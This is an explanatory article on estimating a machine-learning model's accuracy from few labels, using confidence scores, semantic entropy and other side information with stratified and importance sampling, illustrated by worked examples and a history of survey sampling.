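# Using side information to choose test cases when estimating a model's accuracy: stratification and importance sampling

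## Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample

The accuracy of a machine-learning model is the share of inputs for which it gives the correct answer. To measure it, someone has to label each test input by supplying the correct answer or judging the model's answer. Inputs are usually plentiful but labels are often scarce, so evaluators label a small sample and use it to estimate accuracy on the whole collection. The simplest method is to draw the sample at random, giving every input the same chance of selection. But evaluators often know something about each input before it is labelled, such as how confident the model was in its answer, and survey statisticians worked out decades ago how to use such information to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The two main techniques are stratified sampling, which divides the inputs into groups and samples each group separately,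 and importance sampling, which gives some inputs a higher chance of selection and then reweights the results.

The cost of a label depends on the task. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to know how well a foreign company's image classifier works on its own patients. Scans are easy to collect, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) notes that labelling test cases for models that look for security holes in code may need a security analyst. With language models, running the model can also be expensive. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites $9,337 in usage fees for a single evaluation on HELM, a large suite of language-model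 tests. The paper's intended users include laboratories that check every new variant of a model, medical and legal teams whose experts must grade the answers, and safety teams that pay for access to other companies' models. With agents, which carry out a task over many steps, one test case can be an entire run. Anyone who monitors a deployed model has to keep collecting labels, because last month's accuracy is a poor guide once the inputs have changed.

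### The pool and the budget

The *target model* is the model whose accuracy the evaluator wants to know. It stays fixed during the test. The *pool* is the set of N unlabelled inputs from which the evaluator draws test cases, and the *label budget* n is the number of inputs the evaluator can get labelled, usually a small fraction of N. *Side information* is anything the evaluator knows about every input in the pool before labelling; survey statisticians call it an auxiliary variable.

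Write z = 1 for an input on which the target model is wrong and z = 0 for an input on which it is right. The pool's error rate p is the sum of all N values of z divided by N, and accuracy is 1 − p. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, set the problem up in the same way. The values of z are unknown but they are not random. All the randomness lies in which inputs the evaluator happens to draw, and that is something the evaluator controls. (If a model answers differently from one run to the next, z can stand for the outcome of one run. Variation between runs is then a separate source of error.)

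Most people want to know how accurate a model will be on cases outside the pool. The hospital, for example, cares about next year's patients rather than the scans on its disk. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions and aims to estimate accuracy over all of them. Wu and colleagues instead treat the bank of questions as the entire population, because curated test suites often include adversarial and edge cases and need not resemble what users ask.

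Stratified and importance sampling estimate accuracy on the pool. How well that estimate applies to future inputs depends on how the pool was collected. If the pool is a random draw from the future stream, pool accuracy and future accuracy will be close. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) drops the difference from its error formula on the grounds that it is small when the labelled sample is much smaller than the pool. If the pool dates from last year and the users have changed since, the two accuracies may differ more, and no choice of which inputs to label will correct that difference.

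### Measuring the error of an estimate

*Simple random sampling*, the baseline for the other methods, gives every input in the pool the same chance of selection. The estimate of p is the number of errors in the sample divided by n.

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over all the samples that the procedure could have drawn equals the true value. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used essentially this definition. Unbiasedness is a property of the procedure, so a single estimate can still be far from the true value. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean, and its square root, the *standard error*, is the typical size of an unbiased estimate's error. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias,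 so we can use it to compare biased procedures with unbiased ones.

For simple random sampling, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator never draws the same input twice, the standard error is a little smaller, by the factor

√( (N − n) / (N − 1) ).

This finite-pool correction falls to zero when n reaches N, because an evaluator who has labelled the whole pool knows p exactly.

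*Relative efficiency* is the baseline's mean squared error divided by that of the method being compared with it. A value of 2 means the method has half the baseline's mean squared error. Because the variance of simple random sampling is proportional to 1/n, the method also needs about half as many labels for the same precision, as long as the sample is a small part of the pool.

### A pool of 10,000 inputs

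In a hypothetical example, the pool holds 10,000 inputs and the evaluator can label 200 of them. The evaluator sorts the inputs into three groups by the target model's confidence. They know which group each input belongs to, but not the groups' error rates.

| Group | Inputs | Error rate | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Unsure | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
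| Whole pool | 10,000 | 11.4% | 1,140 |

The true accuracy is 88.6%. A simple random sample of 200 contains 22.8 errors on average, and the standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.114 × 0.886 / 200), or 2.25 percentage points. The finite-pool correction reduces this to 2.22. About two samples in three would give an estimate between 9% and 14%, which is a wide range for judging whether a new version of the model is slightly better than the old one. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 920 labels.

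Pool size hardly affects the precision of the estimate. With a million inputs and the same error rate, 200 labels would still give an uncertainty of 2.25 points. Survey statisticians recognised early on that precision depends largely on the sample size and not on the fraction sampled, according to the history of the field in *Sample survey theory and methods*.

The example also shows how much pool accuracy is likely to differ from future accuracy. If the 10,000 inputs are a random draw from the stream the model will face, an evaluator who labelled all of them would still estimate future accuracy with a standard error of 0.32 points. Combining this with the 2.22 points of sampling error (by taking the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 2.25 again, the figure without the finite-pool correction. An evaluator who wants future accuracy can therefore leave the correction out. Choosing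 inputs from the pool more cleverly can reduce only the 2.22 points of sampling error.

There is clearly room to shrink it. On average, 140 of the 200 randomly chosen cases come from the confident group, and the model gets fewer than three of them wrong. Only 20 come from the unsure group, and it gets 12 of those wrong. The evaluator therefore spends most of the money checking cases the model was already likely to get right.

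### Uneven selection without bias

Labelling only the inputs that look hardest biases the accuracy estimate if the evaluator simply averages the results. If all 200 labels come from the unsure group, the expected error rate is 60%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 40% when the true accuracy is 88.6%. Labelling all 1,000 unsure inputs removes the sampling error but leaves the bias of 48.6 points unchanged. Drawing half the labels from the unsure group and half from the whole pool still gives an average error rate of 35.7%, about three times the true rate.

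The evaluator can still sample the hard inputs more heavily, provided the draw is random and each input's chance of selection is known. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 inputs at random from the 1,000 in the unsure group and 100 from the other 9,000. Each sampled input from the unsure group had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 inputs in the pool. Each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance, so it stands for 90. On average, the sample contains 60 errors from the unsure group, which stand for 600, and 6 from the rest, which stand for 540. The estimated total therefore averages 1,140 errors, which is the true number.

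That calculation works even if the confidence scores carry no information about errors. If the 1,000 "unsure" inputs were a random tenth of the pool, the model would be wrong on 11.4% of them, the same rate as on the rest. The same design would then find 11.4 errors on average in each half of the sample. Scaled up to their groups, these represent 114 and 1,026 errors, which again total 1,140.

The estimate is correct on average whether or not the scores are useful, but its precision depends on them. With useful scores, this design has a standard error of 2.19 points, slightly better than simple random sampling (the even split is crude, and better ones exist). With worthless scores, the standard error is 2.88 points and the relative efficiency is 0.61, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 122 random ones. An evaluator who trusts a bad signal can therefore get a less precise estimate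 than one who ignores it.

An estimate can be unbiased even when the side information is wrong, provided that each input's chance of selection is known and above zero. Picking only the hardest inputs breaks this condition because all the others have no chance of being selected. Wu and colleagues use a statistical model of past test results to decide which questions to ask, and they prove that their estimate is unbiased however badly that model fits. Several other methods for choosing test inputs lack this guarantee. For example, the heuristics PACE and DeepReduce pick inputs meant to be representative of the pool, but Guerriero and colleagues note that neither guarantees an unbiased estimate.

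### From census sheets to neural networks

The dispute over whether to sample at random or choose a sample that looks representative is about a century old. In the 1920s, statisticians accepted both random selection and purposive selection as ways to sample a population instead of taking a census. In purposive selection, the statistician picks units so that the sample matches the population on known averages. A 1926 report to the International Statistical Institute treated the two methods as more or less equally good.

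Neyman's paper ended that, and an Italian example accounted for much of its persuasiveness. The original sheets of Italy's 1921 census were due to be destroyed, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a portion to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample would match the nation on seven characteristics. The sample matched the national averages of those seven, but the agreement was often poor on other characteristics and worse still for frequency distributions. Neyman argued that the accuracy of a purposive sample depends on hypotheses that only an extensive enquiry could check, while the accuracy of a random sample can be stated "whatever the unknown properties of the population". He thought a purposive sample might sometimes give perfect results, but attributed that to intuition and luck.

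He also dropped Arthur Bowley's requirement that every unit have the same chance of selection. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published the general estimator for unequal chances, which weights each sampled unit by the inverse of its chance of inclusion, as in the example above.

Software engineers also sample test cases. A conventional program is deterministic, so *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) based its statistics on how people use the program. Use mattered as well as the number of bugs, because some errors in IBM's released products caused a failure every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years, so engineers could remove more than 60% of the errors and lower the failure rate by less than 3%. To measure reliability, a tester therefore had to draw test cases with the probabilities they would have in real use.

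This practice became known as *operational testing*. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, contrast it with debug testing, which looks for failures in order to fix them and, in their view, gives the tester no technically defensible estimate of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, explain how an operational tester can deliberately use a mix of test cases that differs from real use and correct for the difference when estimating reliability.

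*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) is an early study of stratified sampling for estimating a classifier's accuracy from a limited number of labels. It lists only four earlier works on sampling for classifier evaluation. In 2019, Li and colleagues applied operational testing to deep neural networks. They argued that it suits these models better than searching for bugs, because any statistical model is expected to make some wrong predictions, and finding one does little to help repair the model. They chose inputs based on the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision.

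Work on testing language models with fewer test cases has grown quickly since 2024. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on estimating a full benchmark result from part of the benchmark. Much of this work has returned to something like purposive selection, since, as Wu and colleagues observe, all but one of the methods they reviewed for scoring a model on a fraction of a benchmark lack a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data. Asgari and colleagues compared 12 other strategies with simple random sampling on 17 models fine-tuned for code tasks. Only some of the findings from image classifiers held for these models, and how well a strategy worked varied considerably with the task, the model and the kind of side information it used.

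## Side information that predicts where a model errs

Side information makes an accuracy estimate more precise when the model's error rate varies with it. In the pool of 10,000, for example, the three confidence groups have error rates of 2%, 20% and 60%. Evaluators can use many signals besides confidence. Some take almost no extra work to obtain, while others require several runs of the model for each input or access that an outside evaluator rarely has.

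### The explained share of variance

Over the whole pool, the outcome z (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer) has variance p(1 − p). Any division of the pool into groups splits that variance into two parts. If W is a group's share of the pool and p_g its error rate, then

p(1 − p) = Σ W (p_g − p)² + Σ W p_g(1 − p_g),

where both sums run over the groups. The first sum is the variation between the groups' error rates, and the second is the variation left inside the groups. The *explained share of variance*, R², is the first sum divided by p(1 − p).

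In the example, the total variance is 0.1010 and the variance between groups is 0.0313, so confidence explains 31% of the variance. About three quarters of the explained variance comes from the 1,000 unsure inputs, because their error rate is far from the average.

Suppose the evaluator now gives each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool. Chance can no longer put too many unsure inputs in the sample or too few, so differences between groups stop contributing to the error. Only the variation inside the groups remains, and the relative efficiency is

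1 / (1 − R²).

With R² = 0.31 this is 1.45, and the standard error with 200 labels falls from 2.25 points to 1.87. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive the same expression for the best linear adjustment of an estimate using several signals.

The formula does not require the signal to be *calibrated*. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that the model is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. Suppose the model in the example reported 99% confidence for the first group, 98% for the second and 97% for the third. It would be far too confident about the unsure inputs, but the evaluator could form the same three groups and get the same gain. If the model instead reported its overall accuracy, 88.6%, for every input, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the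 signal would be useless because all the inputs would fall into one group.

Overconfidence is a problem when it pushes a model's confidence scores so close together that the evaluator can't use them to tell inputs apart. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. That pattern narrows the range of the scores, though it can leave their order unchanged.

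Most studies of uncertainty signals report a different number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A signal with no predictive value has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.0. The three groups in the example have an AUROC of 0.87.

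AUROC is an imperfect guide to the gain because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. If every group's error rate fell to a tenth, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the explained share would drop from 31% to under 3%. An evaluator could then gain very little from proportional sampling, and would have to label extra cases from the riskier groups to benefit much from the signal.

### Class probabilities and stated confidence

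A classifier's last layer outputs a probability for each class. Guerriero and colleagues define confidence as the largest of these, the *top-class probability*. *Predictive entropy* uses the whole list:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Two inputs with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top-class probability but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95 (with natural logarithms). Both measures come free with the prediction.

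An evaluator may not be able to see a language model's probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies selling access to frontier models often withhold them. The evaluator can instead add one line to the prompt asking the model to state its confidence as a number. A related measure, P(True), does need probabilities. The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

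Models differ widely in how much of the confidence scale they use. In ConfidenceBench, a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often at each higher level. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated its confidence in nearly all its answers at either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a more extreme case in GPT-5.6-sol, which rated almost all its answers between 90% and 100%, so an evaluator who sorted them into ten-point bands would get practically one group. On the 123 answers in that band under ordinary conditions, the model's mean stated confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 83%.

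### Distance from the training data

A network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes two measures based on this idea. Both compare a new input's *activation trace* with the traces recorded on the training data. The activation trace a(x) is the list of values that the network's neurons take when it processes input x.

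*Likelihood-based surprise adequacy* (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new one. With M training inputs x_i and a smooth bump function K centred on each trace, the estimated density and the surprise are

f(x) = (1/M) Σ K(a(x) − a(x_i)) and LSA(x) = −log f(x).

An input in a low-density region has a high surprise. To keep the calculation manageable, Kim and colleagues use a single layer and drop neurons whose values hardly vary. For classifiers, they compare an input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

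*Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) measures how close an input lies to the boundary between classes. Let x_a be the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as x. Let x_b be the training input nearest to x_a that the network puts in any other class. Then

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x_a)‖ / ‖a(x_a) − a(x_b)‖.

If x_a is 4 units from the other class, an input 2 units from x_a scores 0.5 and an input 6 units away scores 1.5. (Guerriero and colleagues describe the distance to the other class as measured from x itself, not from x_a.) DSA needs classes, so it does not apply to a model that predicts a quantity such as a steering angle. *MetaSel* (2025) tests three surprise measures, including a later variant that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the activations.

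The number of distances to compute grows with the size of the pool times the size of the training set, so 10,000 inputs and 50,000 training images could require 500 million distances. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents an optimised program that gives equivalent results in up to 97% less time. Access is a greater obstacle than running time, because the evaluator needs both the training data and the network's internal activations.

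*Autoencoder reconstruction error* avoids the target model altogether. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for inputs like its training examples, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. For an image with W × H pixels and C colour channels, the error is

ε = (1 / WHC) Σ (d − d′)²,

where d is an original pixel value, d′ the rebuilt value, and the sum covers every pixel and channel. Guerriero and colleagues used this signal for models that predict quantities, where there is no top-class probability to use.

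### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability distribution over the next token at every step. Predictive entropy can be extended to such answers by averaging the entropies of these distributions. For long answers this average is a poor signal, because much of the uncertainty concerns wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give the example of a model that is certain the capital of France is Paris but gets different token-level scores for "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris". When they gave more weight to the tokens that bear on the answer, the token-level estimates improved.

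Overconfidence also weakens the signal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, argue that it squeezes token-level entropies into a narrow band near zero. When they used the average to choose test questions on four benchmarks, they did no better than simple random sampling. (The same selection method also failed with a better signal, so that result does not settle how much of the failure was due to token-level entropy.)

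*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy* to separate meaning from wording. The evaluator asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of meaning c. The original method obtains p_c by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. Without access to those, the evaluator can use the fraction of answers in each group.

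Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy over meanings would have been zero. But if no two answers had the same wording, an entropy computed over the distinct texts would be log 10, or 2.30, in both cases, so it could not distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that is guessing.

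*Self-consistency* is the fraction of the answers that agree with the most common one, here 0.6. It is related to semantic entropy in the same way that the top-class probability is related to predictive entropy. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, a program can group the answers by comparing the final answers. Free text is harder to group. The usual method puts two answers in one group if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other, but this often separates answers that differ only in length. Hoche and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and the mean similarity score was 0.29 out of 1. They trained a replacement that processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, their best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with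 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

This signal requires ten answers per question, which takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues reduce the compute by generating the ten answers with a smaller surrogate model instead of the target. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes another way to save compute, which is to train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

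### Second models and past results

The evaluator can also have a surrogate model answer each question once and check whether its answer matches the target's. If the surrogate outputs probabilities, the probability it assigns to the target's answer gives a finer signal. The comparison helps only if the two models make different mistakes, because it misses an error when both give the same wrong answer.

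An automatic judge is a language model that reads the question and the target's answer and grades the answer. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge to build several signals. They averaged its scores over three versions of the prompt, and used the variance among the three scores as a separate measure of uncertainty. The judge also compared the target's answer with those of three other models, each time in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position. This takes nine judge calls per question.

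A judge can seem accurate and still be poor at separating wrong answers from correct ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked GPT-5.5 to judge other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. It accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. In the pool of 10,000, a judge with those rates would reject about 2,060 answers, of which 33% would be wrong, and accept the rest, of which 6% would be wrong. Splitting the pool by the judge's verdict would explain only 12% of the variance, less than half as much as the three confidence groups explain.

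For questions that evaluators have used before, the results of earlier models are another signal. The simplest version is the share of earlier models that got each question wrong, which requires no new testing if someone has kept the results. Wu and colleagues build their statistical model from such records, but a new pool of questions has none. Questions with such records usually have correct answers already, so testing on fewer of them mainly saves the work of running the new model and grading its output.

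A signal may be impractical if computing it requires running the target model on the whole pool. If each test case is an hour-long agent run, an evaluator can hardly run all 10,000 just to choose 200.

| Signal | Target runs per input | What else the evaluator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-class probability or predictive entropy | 1 | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 | An extra line in the prompt |
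| Surprise adequacy | 1 | Internal activations and the training data |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | An autoencoder trained on familiar inputs |
| Semantic entropy of the target | about 10 | A way to group answers by meaning |
| Semantic entropy of a surrogate | 0 | About 10 surrogate answers, and a way to group them |
| Disagreement with a surrogate | 1 | One surrogate answer |
| Judge scores | 1 | One or more judge calls (nine for Zhang and colleagues) |
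| Earlier models' results | 0 | Stored results on the same questions |

### How well the signals rank errors

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest recent test of self-consistency. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students put questions to three models from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For each model and benchmark, Ding computed the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right.

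All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A straight-line fit on the ranks would explain between 4% and 35% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. For 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Ding also compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.31, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19, but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance.

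These models are now old, and newer results conflict about which signal is best. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, far above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra answers. Those figures are rough because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite for a model that Apple runs on its own devices. The model's stated confidence stayed near 99%, and its AUROCs of 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on arithmetic were barely better than chance. Agreement among five answers did clearly better on both.

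The best signal seems to depend on the model and the task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models and found that measures of agreement among repeated answers did best overall, although results varied by type of task. For generated code, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested 23 signals and found none that ranked failures reliably across models and benchmarks. Agents' ratings of their own work look even worse. In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by 20 points on average. Their ratings also had little correlation with the results, which is the more serious problem because a constant error of 20 points would do no harm.

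Two studies that simulated small label budgets report enough to calculate the explained share. Choi and colleagues grouped about 8,000 of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by stated confidence. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 points. A simple random sample would have had a standard error of about 2.76 points, so stated confidence explained roughly a fifth of the variance. Liu and colleagues grouped the questions of another benchmark by the semantic entropy of a small surrogate model. Proportional sampling reduced the mean squared error to 91% of the baseline's, so semantic entropy explained about 9% of the variance. By these standards, the signal in the hypothetical pool is good, since it explains 31%.

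### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

The confident group in the example contains 140 errors, about one in eight of the total, and confidence scores can't be used to find them. Asking the model again often doesn't help. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who tried them. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions. Shuffling the options between repeated runs could remove some of this false agreement.

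A second model can make the same errors as the model being tested. Ding ran three Claude models on 46 of the same GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a given Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, against 27% to 38% expected by chance, though each comparison rested on 15 questions or fewer. All four models were wrong on six of the 46. Earlier models' graded results may be the best signal for these shared errors, because they record that the answers were wrong, however confident the models were.

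A model can be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between the two even when the picture shows a horse, and it may give nearly all of the probability to one. Ou and colleagues note that language models can be overconfident about specialised subjects or events that happened after their training. Surprise adequacy and reconstruction error are better suited to finding such inputs, but they require the training data, which few people outside the company that built a language model have.

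An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily hard to classify. Kim and colleagues used surprise scores to detect adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, with AUROCs of up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.945 on small photographs. These results show that the scores can be used to detect tampering, but the images a model misclassifies in an ordinary pool may look nothing like tampered ones. A busy photograph, for example, can be hard for an autoencoder to reconstruct even when it is easy to classify.

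## Dividing the test pool into groups

Once every input in the pool has a score, such as the model's confidence, the evaluator can use the scores to decide which inputs to label. The simplest way to do so is *stratified sampling*:

1. Sort or cluster the pool by its scores and divide it into groups, or *strata* (singular: stratum), so that every input belongs to exactly one.
2. Decide how many labels to spend on each stratum.
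3. Draw that number of inputs at random from each stratum and label them.
4. Calculate the error rate in each stratum's sample, then average these rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of the pool.

If stratum g makes up a share W_g of the pool and has a sample error rate of p̂_g, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_g p̂_g.

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool. In the pool of 10,000, it divides the 200 labels into 140 for the confident group, 40 for the middle group and 20 for the unsure group. Suppose the evaluator finds 3, 9 and 11 errors. The sample error rates are 2.1%, 22.5% and 55%, and their weighted average is 11.5%. Dividing all 23 errors by 200 gives the same result, because every label represents the same number of inputs.

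The estimate is unbiased. Inside a stratum every input has the same chance of selection, so the sample error rate is correct on average, and the weighted sum is therefore correct too:

E[p̂_g] = p_g, so

E[p̂] = Σ W_g E[p̂_g] = Σ W_g p_g = p.

The proof works for any division of the pool, even an alphabetical one, as long as every stratum has at least one label and the evaluator fixes the strata before seeing the labels. If the evaluator redraws the boundaries around the errors that turned up, the labeled cases are no longer a random sample of each stratum. Choi and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They used GPT-5.5's stated confidence to form the strata and drew 5,000 stratified samples of its answers at each of several label budgets. The average estimate was very close to the true accuracy.

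### The variance that grouping removes

The evaluator samples each stratum independently, so the variances add up. Leaving out the finite-pool correction, the variance of the estimate with n_g labels in stratum g is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_g² p_g(1 − p_g) / n_g.

With proportional allocation, n_g = W_g n, and this becomes

Var(p̂) = (1/n) Σ W_g p_g(1 − p_g).

The variation between the groups' error rates is gone, so only the variation within the groups remains. The table shows how much each group in the example contributes to each kind of variation.

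| Group | Between groups | Inside groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.0062 | 0.0137 |
| Middle | 0.0015 | 0.0320 |
| Unsure | 0.0236 | 0.0240 |
| Total | 0.0313 | 0.0697 |

Removing the 0.0313 lowers the standard error from 2.25 points to 1.87, so the 200 stratified labels are worth about 290 random ones.

In a simple random sample of 200, the number of unsure inputs varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4. If the sample contains 26, and the extra six replace confident inputs, its expected error rate rises by 1.7 percentage points. A stratified sample always contains 20.

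Subtracting one variance from the other shows how much proportional allocation saves:

(1/n) Σ W_g (p_g − p)².

The saving is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. If the scores are worthless and all the strata have the same error rate, the saving is zero and the evaluator loses nothing, whereas splitting the labels evenly between the unsure inputs and the rest of the pool would make the estimate less precise.

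Anurag Kumar and Bhiksha Raj derive a small exception in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*. The formulas above treat the strata as large. When strata are tiny and have the same error rate, stratified sampling is slightly worse than simple random sampling. When inputs are drawn without repeats, each error drawn leaves fewer errors for later draws, so the total number of errors in the sample varies less. In a simple random sample this affects all the remaining draws, but in a stratified sample it affects only those from the same stratum. If the error rates are equal, the variance rises by less than 0.1% with ten strata of 1,000 inputs each, and by 2% with 200 strata of 50 inputs and one label in each.

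Rounding causes more trouble in practice. The allocation for a stratum of 30 inputs is 0.6 of a label, and rounding this down to zero would bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by merging neighbouring strata until each has at least 25 inputs, and by giving every stratum at least one label.

### Where to put the boundaries

The simplest rules divide the scores into *equal-width bins*, such as 0 to 20% confidence and 20 to 40%, or into *quantile bins*, which hold equal numbers of inputs. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups answers by quantiles of an automatic judge's confidence.

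The *Dalenius–Hodges rule*, from 1959, is a compromise between the two. The evaluator counts the inputs in many narrow bins, takes the square root of each count, and places the boundaries so that each stratum has about the same total of square roots. Suppose that nine narrow confidence bins in the example hold, from least to most confident,

100, 100, 400, 400, 400, 1,600, 900, 2,500 and 3,600 inputs.

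The first four bins are the unsure group, the next two are the middle group and the last three are the confident group. The square roots are 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 40, 30, 50 and 60, which add up to 260, so each of three strata should total about 87. The closest boundaries come after the fifth and seventh bins.

*k-means clustering* can group inputs by one score or by many features. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each input to the nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average of its inputs. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The resulting groups have a small total squared distance between inputs and their centres.

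The table compares the rules for three strata with proportional allocation, assuming that the error rate is constant within each of the original groups.

| Rule | Inputs per stratum, least confident first | Variance explained | Relative efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-width bins | 600, 2,400, 7,000 | 26% | 1.35 |
| Quantile bins | 3,333 in each | 17% | 1.21 |
| Dalenius–Hodges | 1,400, 2,500, 6,100 | 25% | 1.33 |
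| k-means on the true error rates | 1,000, 2,000, 7,000 | 31% | 1.45 |

Three quantile bins do badly here because two of them contain only confident inputs, which have the same error rate, and the third mixes the unsure and middle groups. Ten quantile bins would separate the original groups and recover the full gain.

Fogliato and colleagues prove that k-means is the right criterion for proportional allocation if the evaluator knows each input's chance of error, r. The variance of outcomes inside a stratum is roughly the average of r(1 − r) plus the variance of r. The first term comes from uncertainty about individual inputs, and its total is the same however the evaluator divides the pool. The boundaries therefore affect only the second term, which k-means on the values of r minimises. In practice, the evaluator has to use predictions in place of r.

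No rule is consistently best on real data. Kumar and Raj compared seven of them on three text and benchmark datasets, with test sets of about 16,000 to 700,000 inputs and 3,000 repeated samples. With proportional allocation, equal-width bins were generally best for news stories, where they reduced the variance by 40% to 45% in some cases. Quantile bins and k-means were slightly better on the other two datasets. The Dalenius–Hodges rule did almost as well as k-means on one of them, although Dalenius and Hodges designed it for unequal quotas.

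### How many strata

More strata capture finer differences in the score, but the benefit of adding them shrinks quickly. If the predicted error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 40%, dividing that range into K equal slices leaves 1/K² of the variance of the predictions inside the strata, which is 25% with two strata, 4% with five and 1% with ten. Adding strata doesn't reduce the variation in outcomes that the predictions can't explain.

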